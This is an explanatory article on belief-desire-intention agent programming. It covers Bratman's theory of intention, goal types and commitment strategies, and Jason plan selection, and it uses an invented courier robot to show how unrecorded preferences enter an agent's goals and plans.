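# Belief-desire-intention agents: how goals and plans are specified, and how hidden bias in them is checked

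## What is a belief-desire-intention agent, and how does it decide?

A belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent is a computer program that decides what to do using explicit records of its beliefs, desires and intentions. Its beliefs describe the state of the world, its desires describe outcomes worth bringing about, and its intentions are the commitments it is already carrying out. Programmers have built such agents since the 1980s, mostly for tasks where conditions change while the program runs, such as steering a mobile robot, diagnosing faults in a spacecraft, or managing air traffic.

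The terms "belief", "desire" and "intention" come from everyday talk about people, but they have simpler meanings inside a program. A belief is a database entry that the program acts on even if it is wrong. Engineers like the design largely because somebody can open the database and read the entry. Agiollo and Omicini note in their survey of the field, *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (2025), that advocates of BDI agents count intelligibility and verifiability among their strengths. It is harder to tell whether those readable records contain everything that influences the agent's choice.

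### Why beliefs and desires are not enough

The belief-desire-intention design is based on the philosopher Michael Bratman's theory of human action. "We are planning creatures," Bratman (1984) wrote in *Two Faces of Intention*. People settle things in advance, sometimes between options that their desires and beliefs rate as equally attractive, and these decisions then guide their later conduct in a way that a mere desire does not. Bratman rejected the view, common at the time, that beliefs and desires are enough to explain action and that an intention is just some combination of them. On that view, a woman's intention to walk to the station consists only of attitudes such as wanting to be in Paris and believing that a train leaves at seven.

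His evidence is that we criticise people for conflicting intentions but not for conflicting desires. Someone can rationally want to play basketball today and also want to finish a paper today, knowing there isn't time for both, but she makes a mistake if she *intends* to do both. Her intentions have to be consistent with each other and with her beliefs because they are meant to coordinate what she does over time, and a plan can't do that if it couldn't succeed given what she believes.

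Bratman argued that this demand for consistency means a person can do something intentionally without having intended to do it. In his example, a player works two video games at once, one with each hand, knowing that the games are linked so that he can't hit both targets. Trying for both is sensible, since hitting either wins a reward. If he hits the first target, he does so intentionally. But he can't have intended to hit it, because by symmetry he would also have intended to hit the second, and he knows he can't hit both. He intended only to try. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) reports Hugh McCann's complaint that Bratman's view multiplies intention-like states, and describes an alternative in which the demand for consistency is real but good reasons can outweigh it. The textbook BDI model keeps the strict version, in which an agent's desires may conflict but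 the ones it adopts must be consistent.

Bratman (1987) developed this into a full theory in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason*, the book that later BDI research starts from. In this theory, intentions are elements of partial plans. The argument that mattered most to computer scientists was about time. Under decision theory, an agent should calculate the expected utility of each course of action (how good its possible outcomes are, each weighted by its probability) and take the best. Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, granted that this may suit an ideal agent with unlimited computing power. But a real agent needs time to calculate, and the longer it takes, the more likely the world is to change and make the inputs wrong. The AI planning programs of the day had a similar fault. They searched for a sequence of actions that would work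 from a given starting state, and relied on that state not changing.

Committing to a plan reduces how much an agent has to deliberate. Once a woman has decided to attend a meeting this afternoon, she thinks about how to get there and stops considering other ways to spend the afternoon. Her intention rules out options that conflict with it, and she can build on it when she plans the evening. Intentions save effort only if they are fairly stable, since an agent that reopens every decision at every moment has to weigh all its options again. It is also usually wise to leave plans incomplete. Someone can decide to buy a book today without yet choosing the route to the shop or which credit card to use, because she knows little about how the rest of the day will go.

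Sticking to a plan is sometimes the wrong thing to do, and philosophers have challenged Bratman on this. He gives a pragmatic defence, which is that the habit is useful in the long run. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the resulting dilemma. If the habit's usefulness gives a person a reason for each act of sticking to a plan, then someone who makes a foolish decision thereby gives herself a reason to carry it out, which seems absurd. If it doesn't, Bratman is recommending a habit that he admits is irrational on some occasions. He has since added a different defence, based on the value of governing one's own life, but the debate continues.

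An engineer can probably accept a robot that keeps to its plans and performs well across a thousand trips, even if it would have done better to turn round on one of them. But someone watching that one trip couldn't tell whether the robot kept going because of a sensible policy of persistence or because its program is biased towards that route.

### From philosophy to software

Michael Georgeff and Amy Lansky, Bratman's colleagues in the Rational Agency Project at Stanford, applied the theory to software almost at once. Their paper *Reactive Reasoning and Planning* (Georgeff and Lansky, 1987) described the Procedural Reasoning System (PRS), which controlled a mobile robot called Flakey at the research institute SRI International. PRS kept a database of beliefs, a set of current goals, a library of procedures and a stack of the procedures under way, which served as its intentions. Its successor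 was dMARS, the Distributed Multi-Agent Reasoning System. Meanwhile, Rao and Georgeff (1991) worked out a logic in which time branches into possible futures and intention has equal status with belief and desire. Rao and Georgeff (1995) then used some simplifying assumptions to connect that logic to a practical interpreter and to OASIS, an air-traffic management system then on trial at Sydney airport. But Rao (1996) observed that proving anything in these expressive logics was so complex that builders of real systems treated beliefs, desires and intentions as data structures and did not use the logic. He responded with AgentSpeak(L), a small programming language with exact rules for how an agent program runs. Jason, an interpreter for an extended version of AgentSpeak(L), made the language practical to program in.

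The gap that Rao described matters in practice because a theorem proved in the logic does not automatically hold for the running program. In the logic, the truth of a statement about what an agent believes depends on a set of possible worlds, while the program stores the belief as a row in a table.

### The courier robot

In an invented example, a courier robot has to deliver a sample within 30 minutes and can go by a corridor or a ramp. The ramp is always open and always takes 20 minutes. The corridor is clear on 7 trips in 10, and then it takes 10 minutes. On the other 3, the robot meets an obstruction, loses 25 minutes, and then has to take the ramp, for a total of 45 minutes. The robot cannot tell from the starting point whether the corridor is clear.

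On average the two routes are almost level. The corridor takes

0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 45 = 20.5 minutes,

against 20 for the ramp. Judged by the deadline they are nowhere near level, because the ramp meets it every time and the corridor misses it on 3 trips in 10. Anybody who cares only about the 30 minutes should send the robot up the ramp. Somebody for whom a 10-minute delivery is worth a lot more than a 20-minute one, and a late one not much worse, could reasonably prefer the corridor.

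A *belief* is something recorded as true in the agent's records, such as the robot's entry that the corridor is clear. That entry may date from yesterday and may be false. A *desire* is a state of affairs that the agent would like, such as the sample being delivered or the battery being full. Desires may conflict, as these two do if the charger is at the other end of the building. A *goal* is a desire that the agent has decided to pursue. Goals must normally be consistent with each other, so the robot adopts delivery as its goal and postpones charging. Goals come in several forms, and "have the sample delivered" is one example.

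A *plan* is a stored recipe with a trigger, a context condition, and a body. The trigger is the kind of event that calls for the plan. The context condition is a test that the agent's beliefs must pass before the agent may use the plan. The body consists of actions and subgoals. The courier has two delivery plans, one for each route. An *intention* is a commitment to a goal together with the plan the agent is carrying out for it.

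Usage of these terms varies, which can confuse readers of the original papers. Bratman and colleagues use "plan" only for what an agent has adopted, and treat the recipes in its library as beliefs about which actions produce which effects. Programmers usually use "plan" to mean the recipe, as in the definition above. Agiollo and Omicini have no separate word for an adopted goal and call any desire the agent is actively pursuing an intention.

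### One turn of the interpreter

The interpreter is the loop that puts these records to work. Systems differ in the details, but a single turn runs roughly as follows.

A delivery request arrives while the courier robot is at the pick-up point. The robot's turn begins with perception, when it collects new information from its sensors and message queue. A belief revision function then combines these reports with the old beliefs to update the database, removing contradictions. The robot has received nothing new about the corridor, so the entry "corridor clear" from an earlier trip remains.

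Each new belief or goal is an event. Here the relevant event is the new goal of having the sample delivered. The interpreter searches the plan library for plans whose trigger matches this event and finds both routes. It then checks each plan's context condition against the beliefs. The corridor plan requires the corridor to be clear, and the belief database lists it as clear. The ramp plan requires the ramp to be open, which it always is. Both are therefore *applicable plans*, but the robot can take only one route, so a *selection function* picks between them. If it picks the corridor plan, that plan, joined to the goal, becomes an intention.

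The interpreter then executes one step of the plan, perhaps driving to the corridor door, and repeats the loop instead of running the plan to the end. Some steps are subgoals, such as getting to the far side of the corridor. Reaching a subgoal raises a new event, and the interpreter must find another plan to handle it. Georgeff and Lansky wanted the robot to work this way because planning every detail before moving means doing much of the planning too early. For example, a driver can't know before leaving for the airport which lane she will need to be in.

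In this turn, the interpreter checked that an entry was present in the database. It did not calculate that the corridor fails on 3 trips in 10, or compare a 45-minute journey with a 30-minute limit. According to *The Belief-Desire-Intention Ontology for modelling mental reality and agency* (Zuppiroli, Longo and colleagues, 2025), systems in the PRS line hold beliefs only about the current state of the world, as simple facts with no "or" and no "if" in them. Such a database has no natural way to store the belief that the corridor *would* add 25 minutes *if* something stood in the way. PRS could also hold procedures about its own procedures, which might choose among several relevant plans or estimate how much time was left for further reasoning. But a programmer has to write those as well, and the basic loop runs without them.

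The last part of the turn is *reconsideration*, when the agent decides whether to keep, change or drop a current intention. By default, PRS keeps trying to fulfil its intentions unless a new fact or request activates another procedure. Meyer, Broersen and Herzig (2015), in *BDI Logics*, summarise Bratman's view that an agent abandons an intention once it has achieved it, believes that achieving it is impossible, or has given up a larger intention that this one served.

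Suppose the corridor turns out to be blocked. The robot's sensors detect the obstruction, the belief "corridor clear" is removed from the database, and the corridor plan fails. The delivery goal remains, so the interpreter looks for applicable plans again and finds only the ramp, which takes 20 minutes. By now 25 minutes have passed. If the goal is delivery *within 30 minutes*, it has become impossible, and on Bratman's list the agent should drop it. If the programmer wrote only "have the sample delivered", the goal is still achievable, so the robot takes the ramp, arrives at minute 45, and records a success.

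More frequent reconsideration would not always help, because it takes time too. Bratman and colleagues imagine a repair robot, Rosie, who arrives with a new display tube to replace a broken one and finds that the old tube is repairable. She works through the complicated choice between repair and replacement and correctly decides that repair is slightly better. She would still have done better to fit the new tube without deliberating and move on to her next job. The courier, by contrast, would benefit from reconsidering before the corridor door, when taking the ramp would still be in time, but no new fact has arrived by then to prompt reconsideration.

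### Hidden bias

The courier's stated objective is delivery within 30 minutes, and by that measure the ramp is the better route. Yet in the turn just described, the program sent the robot into the corridor, and it would do so again with the same database entries. Something in the program favours the chance of a 10-minute arrival over the certainty of a 20-minute one. This is an example of a *hidden bias*, which here means a preference for an outcome that is built into an agent's beliefs, goals, plans or selection rules but not recorded in any stated objective.

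The bias is hidden because nobody recorded it, not because anyone concealed it. Every line of the courier's program may be open to inspection, and the programmer may have had no view about the corridor. In most BDI systems, people write the plans and fix them in advance. For example, when PRS was used to handle faults in the space shuttle's thrusters, mission controllers wrote the thruster procedures themselves. People who write procedures include both what usually works and what they would like to happen, and they seldom note separately that they have done so. A hidden bias isn't always a mistake. If early samples are worth the risk of late ones, the robot's owners may well choose the corridor themselves. But without a record of that choice, nobody can check the robot against it.

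In computing, "bias" also commonly means statistical unfairness towards groups of people, as when a program that scores loan applications turns down one group more often than another with the same finances. The courier has a different kind of bias. It treats no group worse than any other, and its preference for the corridor would still be a hidden bias if it only ever carried samples for one person. Both kinds can occur together, for instance if the late deliveries happened to fall mostly on one set of patients, but neither implies the other. The courier could pass a test for unfairness between groups while still missing 3 deadlines in 10.

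The robot's route does not show where the preference came from. It could have come from the beliefs, goals, or plans, or from the rules that select among them.

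## How is a goal specified, and what does the specification leave unsaid?

We can start looking for the courier robot's preference for the corridor in its goal, "Have the sample delivered." Programmers use the word "goal" for two different things, and with one of them the robot can't tell whether it has delivered anything, even though the wording seems to describe its job completely.

### A call for action, or a state to reach

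A *procedural* goal is a call for action. In PRS and AgentSpeak(L), it is little more than the event that triggers a plan. Braubach and Pokahr, in *Representing Long-Term and Interest BDI Goals*, describe such goals as short-lived events with no explicit record. A *declarative* goal describes a state of affairs, such as the sample being at the laboratory, which the agent can compare with its beliefs as it works. De Boer, Hindriks and colleagues (2002), in *Agent Programming with Declarative Goals*, attributed the gap between agent logics and agent programs to the lack of declarative goals in the programming languages.

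In *Declarative & Procedural Goals in Intelligent Agent Systems*, Winikoff, Padgham and colleagues illustrate the difference with a hungry cat. The cat plans to jump onto a chair and from there onto a table, where there is food. Once it is on the chair, somebody moves the chair, so the cat works out a new route by way of a shelf, where it finds food. If its goal is to reach food, it has succeeded by luck and can eat. If its goal is only to carry out the procedure, it walks past the food and continues to the table. If the person moves the food instead of the chair, the cat completes its original plan but doesn't achieve the goal of reaching food, because the table is empty.

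If a nurse who was going that way took the sample to the laboratory, a courier robot with a purely procedural goal would still drive there empty. If the robot completed its route but found the laboratory hatch locked, it would still record a delivery. Programmers accepted these failures for speed, since a robot that reacts to events with ready-made plans doesn't have to reason about its goals while the world changes.

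Winikoff and colleagues combine the two views in the construct Goal(s, P, f), which means "achieve state s using the plans in P, and fail if f becomes true". The agent first checks s and f against its beliefs, and does nothing if either holds. Otherwise it starts a plan from P, and stops as soon as s or f becomes true, even halfway through. If the plan succeeds or fails and neither s nor f holds, the agent tries again from its current situation.

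The construct requires that s and f never both be true, so the programmer has to define the courier's goal carefully. If s were "the sample is at the laboratory" and f were "more than 30 minutes have passed", both would be true after a late delivery. So s has to be "the sample is at the laboratory and no more than 30 minutes have passed". Now suppose the corridor is blocked. The robot gets back at minute 25 and starts up the ramp. At minute 30, when it is a quarter of the way up, f becomes true and the robot abandons the delivery with the sample still on board. The programmer has stated the deadline correctly but hasn't specified whether a late sample is better than none.

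The construct also does not specify which plan the agent should take when several in P are usable. Winikoff and colleagues let the agent take any of them, and the properties they establish hold whichever it takes. Two robots can therefore execute the same goal correctly even if one always chooses the corridor and the other always chooses the ramp.

Hübner, Bordini and Wooldridge, in *Programming Declarative Goals Using Plan Patterns*, get a similar effect in AgentSpeak without changing the language. The programmer ends each delivery plan with a test of whether the agent believes that the sample has arrived. A plan that runs to the end without delivering anything fails this test. Two extra plans handle cases where the sample arrives by luck: one does nothing if the agent already has that belief at the start, and the other drops the goal when the belief appears. In the version of Jason they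 describe, though, the agent tries again after a failure only if the programmer has also written a plan for it. If the programmer forgets to write one, the courier gets a single try, and this limit isn't recorded anywhere.

### Achieve, maintain, test, perform

Goals also differ in what they require over time. *Goals in Agent Systems* (van Riemsdijk, Dastani and Winikoff, 2008) classifies the common types of goal and expresses them in linear temporal logic, which treats a run of the system as a sequence of states. In this notation, ◇φ means that φ holds in some state, now or later, and □φ means that it holds in every state from now on. B φ means that the agent believes φ, and ¬ means "not". The courier could have a goal of each type.

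| Type | What the agent wants | The courier's version | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achievement | A state to come about | The sample is at the laboratory | ◇ delivered |
| Maintenance | A state to go on holding | The battery stays above 20% | □ (charge > 20%) |
| Test (or query) | To know whether something is true | Find out whether the corridor is clear | ◇ (B clear ∨ B ¬clear) |
| Perform | To have carried out an action | Drive to the laboratory | ◇ done(drive) |

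A robot with an empty tray can satisfy the perform goal. The test goal is also weak, because its formula requires only that the robot have a belief on the matter. The robot already believes from an earlier trip that the corridor is clear, so it has met the goal before it moves and has no reason to check. Maintenance goals have a weaker variant, □(¬φ → ◇φ), under which the agent waits for φ to fail and then restores it. A robot with this variant may let its battery run low as long as it eventually recharges, and the formula sets no time limit for doing so.

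The achievement goal in the table has no deadline. If t counts the minutes since the request, the courier's full goal is

◇ (delivered ∧ t ≤ 30).

This formula is true of a run whether the sample arrives at minute 10 or minute 20, and false if it arrives at minute 45. It expresses no preference for early arrival, so it gives the robot no reason to gamble on the corridor. It also gives no reason to avoid the gamble, because a formula about a single run can't express how a plan would turn out across all the runs that might happen.

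Rao and Georgeff's branching-time logic can express part of that. As Meyer and colleagues explain, "optional" before a formula means that the formula holds in at least one possible future, and "inevitable" means that it holds in all of them. Meeting the deadline is optional once the robot commits to the corridor, but inevitable if it takes the ramp. A programmer who wants the ramp could therefore make inevitable punctuality the goal. This goal favors the ramp only if the robot's beliefs allow for an obstruction in the corridor. If the robot believes outright that the corridor is clear, the sample arrives at minute 10 in every future it considers possible, so the corridor satisfies the goal too.

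### When may the agent give up?

Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Intention is Choice with Commitment*, made the conditions for giving up a goal part of its definition. Meyer and colleagues present the definition in a slightly simplified form. An agent has φ as an achievement goal if it prefers that φ eventually be true and believes that φ is false now:

AGoal φ = Pref ◇φ ∧ B ¬φ.

The goal is a *persistent goal* if the agent will keep it until it believes either that φ is true or that φ never will be. With U for "until", that is

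PGoal φ = AGoal φ ∧ (AGoal φ U (B φ ∨ B □¬φ)).

An intention is then a persistent goal that the agent believes it can achieve by an action of its own.

Cohen and Levesque's original version also let the agent stop pursuing a goal for some other reason, which it left unspecified. For example, a student comes home late without his key and plans to climb the wall. Another student arrives and opens the door, so the first student gives up climbing, although he hasn't climbed the wall and still could. The simplified version leaves this condition out because it is hard to prove anything general about an unspecified condition. A working program has to specify it, and a programmer could put a preference there that appears nowhere in the goal.

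The other conditions for dropping a goal all depend on what the agent believes. Meyer and colleagues report an objection by Andreas Herzig and Dominique Longin, who ask what happens when an agent knows it will never find out whether it has succeeded, like a general whose messengers never return. On Cohen and Levesque's definition, the general can have the goal that his message arrives even though he knows he will never be able to drop that goal as achieved. Herzig and Longin's remedy is to make the agent's goal that it come to *believe* that φ is true. A courier that leaves samples in an unattended box would then need some way of confirming that each one had arrived. However, a false confirmation would satisfy the revised goal as well as a true one.

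Rao and Georgeff treated the conditions for giving up an intention as a design choice and described three commitment strategies. A *blindly committed* agent keeps its intention until it believes that it has succeeded. A *single-minded* agent also drops the intention when it no longer believes that success is possible. An *open-minded* agent keeps the intention until it believes that it has succeeded or the outcome is no longer one of its goals. Rao and Georgeff also require an agent to believe that its goals are achievable in some future, so an agent that loses this belief about a goal also loses the goal. An open-minded agent therefore gives up whenever a single-minded one would, and sometimes earlier.

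At minute 25, the courier is back from the blocked corridor, and its goal includes the deadline. A single-minded courier stops there if it works out that the ramp takes 20 minutes and only 5 are left. If it never does that subtraction, it goes on believing that it can succeed and starts up the ramp. An open-minded courier would also stop at any point if the laboratory cancelled the request and the robot gave up the goal. A blindly committed courier drives on and arrives at minute 45. Rao and Georgeff proved that a blindly committed agent will inevitably come to believe that it has succeeded, assuming their other axioms and that no agent puts off its intentions for ever. The agent must drop the intention some day, and it can do so only if it believes it has succeeded. By minute 45, though, the courier can no longer succeed, so it either keeps its intention for ever, which violates the assumption,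 or ends up with a false belief.

An agent should also not mistake a predicted success for an actual one. Logicians call this the Little Nell problem, after a girl in mortal danger. Her rescuer intends to save her, is confident that he will, concludes that she will be safe, and therefore drops his intention. In Rao and Georgeff's logic this inference is invalid. Believing that she is safe in *some* future does not justify stopping, because she may not be safe in others. Later experiments found that which of the strategies works best in practice depends on how fast the surroundings change.

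### Putting a goal aside

An agent may also put a goal aside without giving it up. In the life cycle that van Riemsdijk and colleagues describe, a newly adopted goal is *suspended*. It becomes *active* when the agent starts to pursue it, and only active goals lead to plans. The agent can suspend an active goal again if something more important comes up, and drops a goal that it has achieved or judges impossible or irrelevant. Braubach and Pokahr call an inactive goal *suspended* if present conditions rule out pursuing it, and an *option* if the agent could pursue it but has chosen other goals.

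In the original PRS, a goal lasts only while the agent has plans left to try. If both of the courier's routes closed for 5 minutes, it would run out of plans and lose the delivery goal. Braubach and Pokahr therefore let a goal stay active with no plan running. This also allows goals that an agent can do nothing to achieve, such as a fan's goal that her football team should win. Such a goal may still keep her from doing something that would hurt the team's chances. This view conflicts with that of van Riemsdijk and colleagues, who define a goal as something the agent has chosen to put effort into.

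Suspending a goal can make an agent miss the goal's deadline. Suppose the courier adopts the delivery goal, suspends it for 12 minutes to charge its battery, and then takes the ramp. It arrives late, at minute 32, even though the goal life cycle allows every step. The courier is late because a rule put charging first, and that rule isn't part of the delivery goal or the charging goal.

Aborting a goal is harder than suspending it, because the agent may be partway through an action. Harland, Morley and colleagues (2014), in *An Operational Semantics for the Goal Life-Cycle in BDI Agents*, define dropping, aborting, suspending and resuming as separate operations, and say that theirs is the first specification of abort and suspend for all the common goal types. A program can delete a record at once, but a courier that aborts halfway up the ramp still has a sample on board and still blocks the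 way. Hübner and colleagues note that an agent cannot undo its physical actions by backtracking, so the programmer may have to supply a clean-up plan.

The programmer must also decide what happens to a larger plan when the agent drops a goal that the plan depends on. Jason has a command for this that takes "true" or "false". With "true", the larger plan continues as if the agent had achieved the goal, and with "false" it fails. If the programmer wrongly chose "true", the courier's hospital could schedule a test on a sample that never arrived.

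### Where goals come from

Most of this literature takes the agent's goals as given. Dignum, Kinny and Sonenberg, in *From Desires, Obligations and Norms to Goals*, argue that formal models have neglected the step from desires to goals, and that an agent working among others has motivations besides its desires. These are *obligations*, which usually come from the agent's own promises and carry penalties, and *norms*, which are the more general rules of its group.

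In one example, a software agent has to buy its owner one copy of a book but has committed to buying three. It has ordered the book from Amazon for $40, won an eBay auction at $35, and promised to buy through a broker called El Cheapo, which has found a copy for $28. The owner can't spend more than $50. Cancelling the Amazon order would probably cost $10, while backing out of the eBay purchase would damage the owner's public reputation. If the agent ranks its options by the penalties for broken obligations, it pays Amazon. If it follows the norm that public commitments come first, it pays eBay. If it follows the desire to spend as little as possible, it buys through El Cheapo, for a total of $38 including the cancellation fee.

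Dignum and colleagues handle such conflicts with preference orderings over possible situations, one for each source of motivation. For desires, they require only that a situation rank above another if it satisfies all the same desires and at least one more. They leave the rest of the ranking to the particular application, and so to whoever builds it. *Representation and Reasoning for Goals in BDI Agents* (Thangarajah, Padgham and Harland, 2002) also uses a preference ordering, but over sets of goals, to decide which conflicting goals an agent keeps.

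Designers can use similar methods for *soft goals*, which an agent should satisfy if it can but may sacrifice. Li and Smith, in *Refining autonomous agents with declarative beliefs and desires*, represent an agent's desire as a list of goals in order of priority, and the agent always pursues the first one it considers achievable. The courier's list might be delivery within 10 minutes, then delivery within 30, then delivery at any time. The robot believes the corridor is clear, so it would try for the 10-minute delivery and enter the corridor. When that failed, it would fall back on the last goal, take the ramp and arrive at minute 45. The courier in the example does the same, but here its preference is written down, so its owners can object to it. A priority list can't express a rate of exchange between goals, such as how much risk of a late delivery is worth accepting to save 10 minutes.

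Li and Smith's own example shows how a preference can enter from outside the list. A driving agent chooses among routes suggested by a navigation device. The specification allows the device to suggest only routes faster than the current one, on the assumption that the agent would never switch to a slower road. This is sensible for many drivers, but a driver who would accept a slower road for its more predictable travel time never gets that suggestion, whatever goals she has given the agent.

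### Foreseen but not intended

Someone who decides to have a tooth filled may be certain that it will hurt, but she doesn't want the pain. A logic of goals should respect this distinction, and the simplest ones don't. Many of them include a rule that if an agent has φ as a goal and believes that φ brings ψ with it, then ψ is also a goal. Dignum and colleagues mention the dental patient as a reason to be dissatisfied with that rule.

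Cohen and Levesque's definition of a persistent goal avoids the problem. In their logic an agent chooses its preferred futures from those it believes possible, so if every such future with a filling includes pain, the patient does in a thin sense "prefer" a future with pain. But she isn't committed to the pain. A persistent goal would last until she had felt the pain or come to think it impossible, whereas she loses this preference as soon as the dentist offers an anaesthetic and she stops expecting pain.

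This is right as an account of intention, but it leaves a gap in a specification. Suppose the courier's designers know that driving through the corridor at night wakes patients, and the robot believes this too. The robot has no goal of waking patients, so it won't try to, but unless it also has a goal of not waking them, the belief won't affect its choice of route. To change the route, somebody has to add a maintenance goal or a preference about noise. Likewise, a designer can truthfully say that the robot never intends to be late, even though it is late on 3 corridor trips in 10.

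Meyer and colleagues describe a definition of intention proposed by David Sadek and Philippe Bretier. In its stronger form, an agent that intends something wants to use every means it believes would work. Critics replied that someone who intended to spend the weekend in Paris would then be committed to stealing a car if the trains were on strike. People who say they intend to go to Paris take it for granted that they won't steal a car to get there, but a program's designers have to rule out such means themselves.

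### Purposes that never reach the program

Some plans have no stated goal. In most BDI languages, a change in the agent's beliefs can trigger a plan instead of a new goal, and programmers use such plans for quick reactions. Bordini, Hübner and colleagues (2020), in *Encapsulating Reactive Behaviour in Goal-based Plans for Programming BDI Agents*, give the example of a plan to make tea, triggered by the event "thirsty". The plan's purpose is to have a cup of tea, but the program doesn't record this. The intended state of affairs, they write, stays "in the mind of the designer". When the plan runs, it creates an intention with no goal attached. They make the same point about a robot that returns to its charging station whenever its battery is low, because the program doesn't state the designer's goal of keeping the charge above some threshold.

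Their remedy is a new plan model in which every plan must belong to an explicit goal. They support it with worked programs and with experiments in which the new versions ran faster. They did not test whether explicit goals help people find mistakes. The argument that explicit goals help is still good, because an inspector can't check whether a plan has served its purpose if nobody has recorded the purpose.

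Suppose the courier had a plan with the event "sample ready" as its trigger and "drive through the corridor to the laboratory" as its body. The designer may have chosen the corridor because urgent samples justify the risk, or because it was never blocked when the plan was written. The code would be the same in either case. Adding the goal "delivered" to the plan would show that the purpose of the trip is to deliver the sample, but it wouldn't show why the designer chose the corridor.

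### What "delivered" omits

Finally, suppose the courier robot has an explicit, declarative achievement goal that contains only the word "delivered". Both routes achieve this goal on every trip, although deliveries through the corridor are sometimes late. When the robot takes the corridor, its preference for that route must therefore come from elsewhere in the program.

Adding the deadline distinguishes the routes, but the goal still doesn't specify whether a 10-minute delivery is better than a 20-minute one, how much risk of lateness is acceptable, or what to do with the sample at minute 31. If the owners don't decide these things, the programmer decides them while writing the plans.

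## How are plans written, and how does the agent choose among them?

The courier's programmer writes one plan for each route, and small details of how she writes them determine which way the robot goes. In Jason's version of AgentSpeak, the program might look like this:

```
~blocked(corridor).        // belief from an earlier trip
open(ramp).

@corridor_route
+!delivered : ~blocked(corridor)
   <- drive(corridor); hand_over(sample).

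@ramp_route
+!delivered : open(ramp)
   <- drive(ramp); hand_over(sample).

-!delivered : true
   <- -~blocked(corridor); !delivered.
```

The first two lines are beliefs. The tilde means "it is false that", so the first belief is that the corridor is not blocked. Each route plan starts with a label, marked by the @ sign, followed by the trigger `+!delivered`, which stands for the arrival of the new goal "delivered". The context condition follows the colon, and the body follows the arrow. The last plan has a different trigger, `-!delivered`, which stands for a failed attempt at the goal. Its body deletes the old entry about the corridor and sets the goal again.

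### From event to intention

When the delivery request arrives, Jason adds the event `+!delivered` to a queue, which it processes in order of arrival. The two route plans are *relevant plans* because their trigger matches this event, while the failure plan's trigger does not. The context conditions of both route plans also hold, so the selection function has to pick one of the two plans.

The definition of AgentSpeak does not specify how an agent chooses among applicable plans. *On the Formal Semantics of Speech-Act Based Communication in an Agent-Oriented Programming Language* (2011), which sets out the language's rules, assumes only that some function selects one. A working interpreter needs a specific rule, and by default Jason takes the first applicable plan in the agent's file, as *Tutorial 3*, an online lesson in Jason programming, explains. In one of the lesson's examples, an agent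 wishes its relatives a happy birthday. The last plan in the file prints a remark about hoping nobody has been forgotten. This plan is always applicable, but the agent uses it only when none of the three plans above it applies.

The courier takes the corridor because the programmer listed the corridor plan first. If she swapped the two plans, the same robot with the same goal and beliefs would take the ramp on every trip and never be late.

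Programmers often rely on this order deliberately. In *Jason*, the interpreter's manual, Bordini and Hübner (2007) describe a robot that collects garbage on Mars with an unreliable arm. One plan applies while the robot still sees garbage on the ground, and has it grab and then check again. The next plan has no condition and does nothing, which ends the attempt. Bordini and Hübner say the two plans together keep the robot trying until the garbage is off the ground, which is true if Jason takes the first plan whenever both apply. If the selection function chose at random, the robot would sometimes drive to the incinerator without the garbage.

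After selecting the corridor plan, Jason creates a new intention containing that plan and starts executing its body. If the corridor is blocked, the action `drive(corridor)` fails and Jason raises the event `-!delivered`, which triggers the last plan in the file. That plan sets the goal again, and Jason repeats the selection with the robot's current beliefs. Jason's online documentation contrasts this with platforms that list the applicable plans once, at the start, and work through the list as plans fail. Those platforms save time, but they may try a plan whose condition no longer holds. Jason's method avoids this, but it may select the plan that just failed.

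The courier's failure plan prevents such a repeat by deleting the old belief `~blocked(corridor)`. The textbook interpreter removes contradictions when it updates beliefs, but in Jason the programmer has to do this. Without the deletion, the robot's sensors would add `blocked(corridor)` while `~blocked(corridor)` remained. The corridor plan would still be applicable and still come first, so the robot would keep driving back to the same obstruction.

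Another selection function chooses which intention gets the next step. By default, Jason runs one step of each intention in turn. A courier with one intention to deliver and another to recharge could end up driving alternately towards the laboratory and the charger. To prevent this, the programmer can mark the delivery plan as "atomic", which makes Jason finish it before running any other intention. But delivery then has priority over charging, and no stated objective records that priority. *Probabilistic Selection in AgentSpeak(L)* (2014) grants that taking turns has been good enough to win programming contests, but argues that Jason agents have trouble when chance affects their surroundings. It supports this with a simple experiment using a gold-mining game from a 2006 contest, but offers the result only as a hint.

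### Two kinds of "not"

The corridor plan's condition, `~blocked(corridor)`, uses what programmers call *strong negation*. It holds only if the robot has a positive belief that the corridor is not blocked. The programmer could instead have written `not blocked(corridor)`, which is *default negation*. That condition holds whenever the robot lacks the belief that the corridor is blocked. In English, both come out as "the corridor is not blocked", but they can give different results:

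| The robot's entries about the corridor | `not blocked(corridor)` | `~blocked(corridor)` |
|---|---|---|
| None | Holds | Fails |
| `blocked(corridor)` | Fails | Fails |
| `~blocked(corridor)` | Holds | Holds |
| Both of these | Fails | Holds |

Suppose the robot has never had a report about the corridor. With default negation, the corridor plan is applicable and comes first, so the robot enters the corridor on no evidence and is late on 3 trips in 10. With strong negation, only the ramp plan is applicable, and the robot arrives on time.

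Default negation works well when the records are complete. If a timetable lists every train and shows none at seven, a traveller can conclude that there isn't one. This relies on what logicians call the *closed-world assumption*, that whatever the records don't contain is false. It is a bad assumption for hospital corridors, because nobody makes a record each time someone leaves a trolley there.

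A programmer can also test for ignorance directly. The condition `not blocked(corridor) & not ~blocked(corridor)` holds only when the robot has no belief either way about whether the corridor is blocked. A plan with this condition could have the robot take the ramp or ask someone.

Strong negation doesn't help the courier in our example, though, because the entry it needs is in its database but out of date. Jason also labels each belief with its source, which can help here. Beliefs from the sensors carry the label "percept", while the agent's own notes and the beliefs that the programmer wrote into the file carry the label "self". If the plan's condition were `~blocked(corridor)[source(percept)]`, the old entry would no longer count. The robot can't see the corridor from the pick-up point, so it would take the ramp.

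### The limits of the plan library

The courier's plans above consist of actions, but most plans also contain subgoals, which need plans of their own. The result is a *goal-plan tree*. Airiau, in *BDI programming*, defines it as a tree in which the plans under a goal are alternatives and the subgoals under a plan are all necessary. A slightly larger version of the courier's program would have this tree:

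```
GOAL delivered
 ├─ PLAN corridor route
 │    ├─ SUBGOAL reach the laboratory
 │    │    └─ PLAN drive through the corridor
 │    └─ SUBGOAL hand over the sample
 │         ├─ PLAN use the hatch
 │         └─ PLAN call a technician
 └─ PLAN ramp route
      ├─ SUBGOAL reach the laboratory
      │    └─ PLAN drive up the ramp
      └─ SUBGOAL hand over the sample
           ├─ PLAN use the hatch
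           └─ PLAN call a technician
```

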